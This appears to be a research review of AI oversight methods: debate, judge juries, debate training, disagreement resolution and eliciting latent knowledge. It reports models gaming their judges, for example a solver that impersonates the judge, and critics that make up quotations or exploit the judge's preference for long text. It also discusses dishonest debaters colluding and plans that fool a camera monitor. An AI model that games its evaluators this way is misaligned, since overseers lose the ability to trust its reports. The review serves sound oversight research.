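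A judge that is much weaker than the debaters can't follow their arguments, which may be what happened to Gemma in both the 2024 and the 2026 study, while a judge as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best somewhere in between, but their human judges benefited even though they were presumably furthest from the debaters in capability. A single scale from weak to strong probably can't describe the gap. A person may know far less about supersonic aircraft than Claude Sonnet 4 and still be better at noticing that a debater is avoiding the question.

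How much a judge can gain or lose from a debate depends on the judge's accuracy beforehand. If an uninformative debate made judges switch a random tenth of their answers, those who started at 85% accuracy would fall to 78%, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did, while those who started at 41% would rise to 43%. A judge who is usually right therefore needs a fairly informative debate just to stay as accurate as before. For the same reason, a study that recruits misinformed judges will tend to show larger gains than one that recruits well-informed ones.

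### Persuasion without better evidence

In all of these experiments, some judges chose the wrong answer even though the opposing debater had a chance to refute it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether a debater can gain votes through style alone. They generated debates about four detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies, or anchoring the judge on an early piece of information. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story.

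On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way, so unscreened padding or jargon would probably have less effect, though a debater trying to win could do the same screening.

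Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had the same speaking order in every version. That side spoke first in two of the four stories, and those two may have been easier.

Liu and colleagues told both sides to stick to the facts of the story, so they argued mostly about what the facts meant, and the debates didn't narrow down to a claim the judge could check. One incidental finding was that, among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, who might have cited a suspect's motive or opportunity. Perhaps physical evidence leaves less room for interpretation. The link is tentative because careful people may both notice physical clues and judge better,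 and some stories may have had more decisive clues than others. To find out whether focusing on physical evidence helps, researchers would have to tell some judges to do it and compare them with the rest.

Judges can also be misled when they can see the evidence themselves. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The models had to accept or reject the answer, which sometimes came with a plausible explanation. No opponent argued against the answer, so the setup resembles consultancy more than debate.

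Judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 29.7% when given a plain explanation, and 28.6% when the explanation was step-by-step reasoning. Forty-one dedicated persuasion techniques worked no better than the plain explanation. Judges accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added.

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to ask whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to say yes. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and *r* the share of right answers it rejects. The theory separates the judge's ability to discriminate, *d*′, from its threshold for accepting an answer, *c*:

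*d*′ = z(*w*) − z(*r*)

*c* = ½ [z(*w*) + z(*r*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower *c* means the judge accepts answers more readily. Explanations also reduced the rejection of right answers, from 23.3% to 12.6% with the plain version. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a *d*′ of 0.54 and a *c* of −0.46 without an explanation, and a *d*′ of 0.61 and a *c* of −0.84 with one. With explanations, the judges told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before but accepted both more readily.

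Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are right. At the average rejection rates above, adding explanations would raise the judge's accuracy from 73% to 82%, because the judge would reject fewer right answers. But the judge would catch only 30% of the errors instead of 42%. An overseer should therefore record rejected right answers and missed errors separately.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although explanations did sway Luna on a second set of questions. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the other models' errors. The judges answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly on their own, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

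Telling judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone. Having them answer the question first, which worked well for Gorbett and Jana's verifiers, increased it by only 13%. The effects varied by model, and the conservative instruction made one model slightly less likely to reject wrong answers.

### Would a jury be harder to fool?

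Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its systematic errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that these errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury, whose members make different mistakes, might reduce the risk.

A panel of judges who make different mistakes could be much harder to fool than a single judge. Suppose a judge misjudges 5% of claims, with errors independent across claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 claims. The chance that at least one of those claims will fool the judge is 99.4%. If five such judges decide by majority and their errors are independent of each other, they get only about 0.12% of claims wrong, and the chance that at least one of the 100 fools the majority drops to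 11%. If all five make the same mistakes, the chance remains 99.4%.

Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of AI models. When they grouped human participants and counted votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final accuracy to 65.3%, the highest figure for any protocol with human judges. The percentages are consistent with about 72 groups, which would mean that weighting got only two more groups right than counting votes equally. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate with each other before answering again. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

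Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI juries made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When Carro and colleagues made the juries discuss the question until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges mostly gave in to the majority. In panels that had to reach consensus, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5% of those in the majority. In three-judge panels that could end in disagreement, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often (26%) than those who were wrong (18%).

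Larger panels of AI judges did no better than smaller ones, but the study's design made this likely. Carro and colleagues gave half of the panels a majority with false beliefs, so panels that voted with their initial majority would be right about half the time, whether they had three members or seven.

Mixed panels gave the most encouraging result. When seven judges from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to change their answer if they were wrong than if they were right. This supports the argument for diverse juries, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the different models may not explain the benefit. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels.

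Their experiments also did not include an opponent looking for the jury's weak points. The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters defended, so the results describe how juries do on average. A debater that can choose which claims to defend is a harder test. The five independent judges in the calculation above are wrong about once in 900 claims, but if a debater had 1,000 claims to choose from, there would be a 69% chance that the judges would make at least one mistake it could use.

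## Do verdicts stay accurate when systems are trained to win them?

Most of the debaters in these experiments were told to win but were not trained against a particular judge. To shape a model's behaviour through debate, developers would use the judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the judge is an AI system, researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

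Training can make a judge's rare mistakes common. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain reassuring phrase. If only one ordinary answer in 1,000 contains it, a test on ordinary answers will barely detect the flaw. But a model that happens to use the phrase during training is fully rewarded every time, so it will use the phrase more and more until the judge accepts nearly everything. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the judge would be exploited during training.

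### Maths problems with the answers withheld

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can keep a judge accurate during training (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, much as a new model would overtake an older one that supervises it.

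Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

1. **Judge alone.** The judge reads the solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour.
2. **Debate.** The same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge votes. If the solver earns 0.75, the critic earns 0.25.
3. **Checked answers.** A program compares the final answer with the answer key. This gives a rough ceiling for the other two.

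The answer key played no part in training under the first two methods. Kenton and colleagues used it only to measure how often the solver was right and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the second measurement they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The judge accepts *TP* right answers and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong answers and *FN* right ones. The result is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 for one that is always wrong. The table shows a made-up case with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

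| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge hacking | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After judge hacking | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 0.97 | 76% | 0.17 |

The judge's accuracy falls only 9 points because most answers are right anyway, but the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) shows that its verdicts have lost most of their usefulness for telling right answers from wrong ones.

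The real runs with the judge alone followed this pattern. The solver's reward kept rising while the MCC declined, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with checked answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

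of the gap between an AI judge and an answer key.

That percentage is uncertain. The published error bounds imply a gain of 0.7 to 3.5 points, or 16% to 75% of the gap, even if the gap itself were exact. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics understate the uncertainty because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They consider the plateau more important than the higher peak, which seems right. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know to stop training at 72.6%. Some of the stability might come from gentler training, though. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so it had less opportunity to learn tricks. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

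Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The solver's success with the judge carried over to new problems better than its success against the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because such a trick can work on any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. Solvers trained with a critic didn't develop these tricks, but they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

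Training also overrode instructions to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower than without that instruction but peaked at a similar level, because solving the problem earned more reward than following the instruction. They call this a mild test. A system that had learned to deceive might resist training more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, also warn that two misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge.

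### Why the critic needs a word limit

In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a length limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward, so the solver can't learn from it. Kenton and colleagues later limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

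Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. The critic sees the solution before writing, while the solver has to anticipate every objection. The critic also gets no reward for agreeing that a solution is right. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

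The 150-word limit can also suppress useful criticism, because a subtle error may take longer to explain. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then made up quotations from the solution, despite the limit on its own length, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge's MCC held up best when the solver could reply, less well with only a critique and worst with neither. With the reply, the solver was nearly as accurate as in the original debate with the stronger judge, although its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

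Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate a critic that lies because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth. Such a critic has learned to object to nearly everything, so an overseer shouldn't reuse it as a monitor without checking its claims.

When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. Lack of ability wasn't the problem, because the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it with the answer key in a separate test. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic needs to classify solutions better than the judge does, but even such a critic still has to get the judge to recognise the truth.

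### Can the solver improve while the judge gets worse?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment, also on maths problems with a critic and a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

Both can happen at once because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose half of its solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After the critic learns to mislead it, the judge accepts only 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.23, but a right solution is four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training still favours right answers. But an overseer who relied on the verdicts would reject 80% of the right solutions.

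Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results partly to the difficulty of the task. The concurrent experiment used MATH, an easier set of problems that its starting model, Qwen3-30B, had largely mastered. Kenton and colleagues think the experiment's researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it something to learn. Easy problems could also encourage spurious objections, because a critic rewarded only for rejections has few real errors to find.

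Critique length may also matter, and the two experiments' results are consistent on this point. A limit of 768 tokens allows several times as much text as 150 words, and Kenton and colleagues' own critics hacked the judge when they could write at length.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, imitated training by selection in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 programming questions, visual puzzles and formal proofs, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. Best-of-*n* selection draws *n* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one the judge rates highest. If *r* is a solution's rank, with 50 the best, the chance that it is selected is

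(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*

The figure for the judge's favourite is 2% when *n* = 1 and 18% when *n* = 10. Selecting critiques works the same way, except that it favours those that lower the judge's rating most.

On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. But selecting the most damaging critiques barely improved accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone.

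Different amounts of optimisation may explain the conflict. During long training, the solver learned to impersonate the judge and used that trick across questions. Selection works on one question at a time, so it can't spread a trick this way. A fixed critic might be enough until the solver learns to defeat it. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility but calls its own result inconclusive, because its sampling was too noisy to detect a small benefit.

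Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, where they were better at finding a specific input that makes the program fail. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a line, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. The critic claimed that the correct answer was 4, and the judge rated the program 0, compared with 0.59 after a weaker critique. Both numbers are wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of a false number, which an overseer could have caught by simulating the walk.

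### Debaters trained on stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an earlier positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B to argue about facts in stories that the judge could read only through verified quotations. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had trained to give better-calibrated verdicts. As the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training also made consultants more convincing, but it didn't make the judge more accurate.

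After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted less, though that decline was barely significant. Rebuttals seem to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading separate arguments from two consultants side by side. The gain probably came mostly from the judge seeing better evidence for both answers.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they measured whether the judge became more accurate, not whether the model did. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* identifies this as a gap in the research, because the aim is to train more accurate models. Kenton and colleagues' solver chose its own answers, so they could measure the model's accuracy directly.

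Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, had no success with prover-estimator debate on questions about the same collection of stories. Their trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find. But their models had only 1 billion parameters, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

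### Facts without an answer key

A judge can check a maths solution by reworking the problem, but it needs records to check whether an agent really ran its tests. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to recognise in subjective domains, and they call transfer beyond verifiable tasks the most critical open question.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is kept out of training. This could reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but it would miss errors that both judges make.

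For facts that the overseer can check with some effort, a better option is to keep a random sample of cases out of training, check them properly and track the judge's MCC on them. About 200 cases would be enough to measure an MCC near 0.6 to within roughly 0.1, and so to notice a collapse like the one in the made-up example. In disputes about a log, verifying quotations would also stop the critic from inventing evidence.

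The overseer can't measure hacking this way when it can't check the claims. It couldn't rely on the judge's growing approval instead, because in the maths runs without a critic, approval kept rising while accuracy fell.

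## Can disagreeing systems settle a fact between themselves?

In a debate, each system has to defend its answer even when the other side has the better argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that lets the systems change their answers and leaves the judge to decide whatever they can't settle. The protocol is modeled on how mediators help people resolve conflicts.

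Disagreement resolution works as follows:

1. Two systems answer a question separately and write out their reasoning. If their answers differ, the discussion begins.
2. Each system reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, which is the premise, step or sub-question on which the disagreement turns.
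3. Each system updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this until their answers match, for at most five turns.
5. The judge reads the final answers and reasoning and gives a verdict. It can reject an answer that both systems accept.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and identify the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, although its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out a 7 and never produced a 6. On the first turn each adopted the other's answer, and on the second they swapped back. On the third, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the missing 7 and kept 3/7, and GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn, both would have answered 6 and the discussion would have stopped.

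### Three endings

Suppose one system starts with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. They can agree on the truth, agree on the error, or still disagree when the turns run out. If these endings have probabilities *P*_T, *P*_E and *P*_D, the judge's accuracy is approximately

(1 − ε_a) · *P*_T + (1 − ε_d) · *q* · *P*_D

Here *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of an open dispute. The small corrections ε_a and ε_d cover cases where the judge rejects an agreed answer or picks an answer neither system gave. *P*_E doesn't appear because a judge who accepts an agreed error is wrong.

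If *P*_T = 0.5, *P*_E = 0.2, *P*_D = 0.3 and the judge is right on 55% of open disputes, accuracy is 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 66.5%, ignoring the corrections. It would be 55% if every dispute went straight to the judge.

The discussion helps here because the systems are right in 71% (0.5/0.7) of the disputes they settle, which is better than the judge would do. A judge who is right 75% of the time would do slightly worse with the discussion, at 72.5%. Both figures assume that the judge is as accurate on the unsettled disputes as on disputes in general, but the unsettled ones are probably harder.

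### What happened in the experiments

Jiang and colleagues used 620 questions that exactly one of two systems initially answered correctly. The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has very hard questions in more than 100 subjects. The two pairs of systems were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker.

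| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent reports | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always follow the stronger system | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of systems, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of the 10. But debate was a weak comparison, because a coin toss between the two answers would have been right 50% of the time. Always following the stronger system did slightly better than either protocol, although an overseer needs past cases to know which system is stronger. The discussion did more than let the stronger system win, because disagreement resolution averaged about 59% and debate about 42% when Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each system started out right about half the time.

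In a comparison that added GPT-4 as a judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judge but lost by about 3 points for the two stronger ones. This fits the formula, since a better judge has less to gain from letting the systems settle disputes themselves.

The judges hardly acted as a check on the systems. The systems agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The published accuracy figures suggest that more than a third of those answers were wrong.

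Discussion between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 made judges less accurate on HLE. Judges were right on about 38% of the two systems' disputes after a discussion, compared with about 57% when they read independent reports from the same systems. Claude Sonnet 4's initial answers were right on 63.6% of the disputes.

The overseer could not have relied on the systems' stated confidence to spot wrong answers, because the systems were usually confident whether they were right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75%, "medium" as 50% and "low" as 25%. On that scale, a system that always answered "high" would have an average squared error of 0.06 when it was right and 0.56 when it was wrong. The systems' actual errors were 0.07–0.14 when right and 0.41–0.55 when wrong.

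These results also leave out disputes in which both systems are wrong, but an overseer can't filter those out in practice. The systems can only choose between their two starting answers, so if both were wrong in a quarter of disputes, an accuracy of 62.1% would fall to about 47%.

Finally, Jiang and colleagues assume that the systems follow instructions in good faith, and they consider debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable to a dishonest system. Disagreement resolution may well be more vulnerable, because a dishonest system can refuse ever to change its answer, and the two systems can then agree only on that answer. If the honest system sometimes gives way, they will sometimes agree on an error. In a debate, the rules would have kept the honest system arguing.

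### When discussion spreads the error

In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), groups of three small models judged whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The judges received the reference answer. They gave separate verdicts, then criticised each other's reasoning until they agreed, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

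All seven groups of judges in the main comparison did worse than their best member alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points. In 35–40% of initial disagreements among three copies of Qwen3 4B, incorrect arguments swayed a judge that had been right. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake spreads easily.

This result conflicts less with the gains from disagreement resolution than it seems to. Laddha and colleagues compared the discussion with its best participant, and disagreement resolution also scored slightly below its best participant (62.1% against 64.6%). Carro and colleagues' panels also lost accuracy when they deliberated until they agreed.

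A system may change its answer even when it is given no argument for doing so. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, asked 23 open-weight models questions, then asked again after telling them what other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model switched from a right answer to the wrong one it was shown. SimpleQA is a set of questions with short factual answers, such as names and dates.

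| What the model was told | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other model gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Four others all give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, especially on GPQA. But among answers that models had kept when one peer was wrong, four wrong peers made them abandon 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Models gave way most on facts they could not work out, such as dates and numbers. They were less likely to follow peers who claimed to be certain than peers who simply stated an answer.

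Telling a model to stand firm makes it less likely to correct its own mistakes. Hussain and Nielbo measured resistance, the share of right answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. The strongest published method, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Asking models to first reason through the question improved both, but only in subjects such as maths and physics where they could work out the answer.

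These rates give a rough idea of how a discussion between two systems might end. If the right system keeps its answer with probability *R* and the wrong one switches with probability *A*, they agree on the right answer after one turn with probability *RA* and on the wrong answer with probability (1 − *R*)(1 − *A*). The table assumes that the two decisions are independent and uses rates measured with four peers, so only the differences between rows matter.

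| MMLU questions and method | *R* | *A* | Agree on the truth | Agree on the error | Still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, no special instruction | 74.9% | 59.6% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| All subjects, Reflection | 82.8% | 44.3% | 37% | 10% | 54% |
| Subjects that allow working out, no special instruction | 70.7% | 62.9% | 44% | 11% | 45% |
| Subjects that allow working out, reasoning first | 77.9% | 72.5% | 56% | 6% | 37% |

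Reflection would leave more disputes unresolved without reducing the number of wrong answers the systems agree on. Reasoning first would nearly halve that number, because each system would have more than the other's answer to consider.

Larger groups have the same difficulty. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles and found that success depended on overturning wrong majorities, and that weaker models were poor at assessing other models' arguments. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier research in which discussion was no more accurate than independent answers combined in the same way.

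Discussion can also remove the disagreement that would have helped the overseer decide which verdicts to check. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI judges decide whether programs were correct, then showed each judge the others' verdicts and reasoning. On 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the vote was split on 16 of the panel's 24 errors. After three rounds, the panel made 22 errors, all unanimous.

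When judges took a second look without seeing the others' verdicts, unanimity still rose about 80% as much, so copying alone doesn't explain the rise. But when judges did see the others' verdicts, 96% of their changes went towards the majority they were shown, and 90% still did when Shu replaced those verdicts with random ones. The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's verdict was unreadable.

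A system that changes its answer to agree with others may still hold the information behind its earlier answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had adopted a majority's wrong answer and found that all four models tested still represented the intermediate fact on which their original answer depended. That doesn't prove they still favoured the original answer, but it is a reason for the overseer to record each system's answer before the discussion begins.

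### Settling the dispute with an outside check

The overseer can also settle a dispute with an outside check, such as running the program that the systems disagree about. Reading the clause and its exceptions settles a dispute over what a contract says. The overseer can repeat a disputed measurement, preferably with a different instrument, since a faulty thermometer will give the same wrong temperature twice.

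Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or using a tool would make models more resistant to wrong peers and more receptive to right ones, but they haven't tested this. The overseer can use the result of such a lookup or tool call directly, whether or not it persuades the systems.

Shu's experiment suggests that checks should come before any discussion. The check ran each program on a fifth of its tests and replaced one judge's vote with the result. This corrected the verdict on two programs when done before the discussion, but on none when done afterwards. One vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split 4–3, and after the discussion almost no panels were still split that way.

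An overseer who trusts a check can let it decide the matter instead of counting it as one vote. One failed test can settle that a program is broken, but a program that passes a few tests may still fail others. When Shu let the sampled tests overrule the panel after the discussion, the tests changed three verdicts, two of them wrongly. Those two programs must have passed the sampled tests and failed others, because any failure in the sample would also have been a failure in the full set that defined the right answer.

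### When is a check worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that the answer the overseer would otherwise accept is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *s* the share of such errors the check would catch, and *c* the cost of checking. If the check raises no false alarms and catching the error prevents the whole loss, it is worth doing when

*s* · *p* · *L* > *c*

Suppose an overseer faces four disputes, and each check would catch every error.

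| Disputed claim | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | Check | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The help page has no spelling mistakes | 50% | $4 | $2 | Proofread the page | $5 |
| All tests pass | 30% | $2,000 | $600 | Rerun the tests | $5 |
| The contract allows early cancellation | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 | Read the contract | $50 |
| The new server is 10% faster | 40% | $1,000 | $400 | Repeat a week of measurements | $900 |

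The overseer should rerun the tests and read the contract. The contract is worth reading even though the chance of error is only 2%, because a mistake would be so expensive. If there is time for only one check, the overseer should rerun the tests, which saves $120 of expected loss per dollar spent, compared with $40 for reading the contract. Rerunning the tests would be worthwhile even if it caught only 60% of errors, because it would still save $360 of expected loss for $5.

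The overseer can estimate *p* from similar disputes it has checked. It shouldn't set *p* to zero once the systems agree. If agreed answers were wrong as often as in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a claim with $2,000 at stake would still carry an expected loss of more than $660. When an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database, requiring a check regardless of the estimate is safer, because a small *p* is hard to measure.

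Repeating the server measurements would cost more than it would save, so the overseer can record the claim as unresolved and keep the old server available for another month. Telling the systems to discuss the claim until they agree would probably produce an answer, but there would be no new measurements to support it.

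## What if a system knows a fact but does not report it plainly?

An overseer acts on what a monitor reports, which can differ from what the monitor knows. Even a monitor that agrees with the overseer about a fact may report the opposite. The agreement theorems exclude this case by assuming honest reports. Without that assumption, the overseer needs another way to find out what the monitor knows, especially about facts the overseer can't check.

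### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. The owner watches the diamond through a camera, and an AI system operates the vault's machinery. The system's predictor works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to a person. Most sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. Some keep thieves out, but others might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens.

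Both kinds of plan produce the same video. To predict the video correctly when a thief uses a picture, the predictor has to account for the picture, so it must hold information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

Asking both parties what a check will show can reveal that their beliefs differ, but not here, because the owner and the system both expect the camera to show a diamond. A scale under the pedestal would provide separate evidence. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a system that searches for plans with good-looking results may find one that fools the scale too.

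### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| What happens | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator | Usable for training |
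|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens and takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | Still there | Gone | Still there | No |

The developers can't use the last case because they would give it the wrong label. The two reporters give the same answers in every other case, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one training has produced. Predictable labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 1% of cases in a predictable way, the human simulator scores 100% and the direct translator scores 99%.

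Using several systems wouldn't reveal the problem. Two human simulators would agree with each other about the diamond, since both predict the same person's conclusion.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the training data. In one, a trusted person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case correctly. A reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker would get such cases wrong, but one that imitates an onlooker who thinks of every trick a person could devise would get them right. That reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows.

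AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, could teach people more of what the system knows. Christiano and colleagues argue that even with perfectly honest assistants, people might still know less than the system, because explaining something to people can take far more computation than learning to predict it. Training a model to explain why each protein folds as it does could take much more computation than training one only to predict the shapes.

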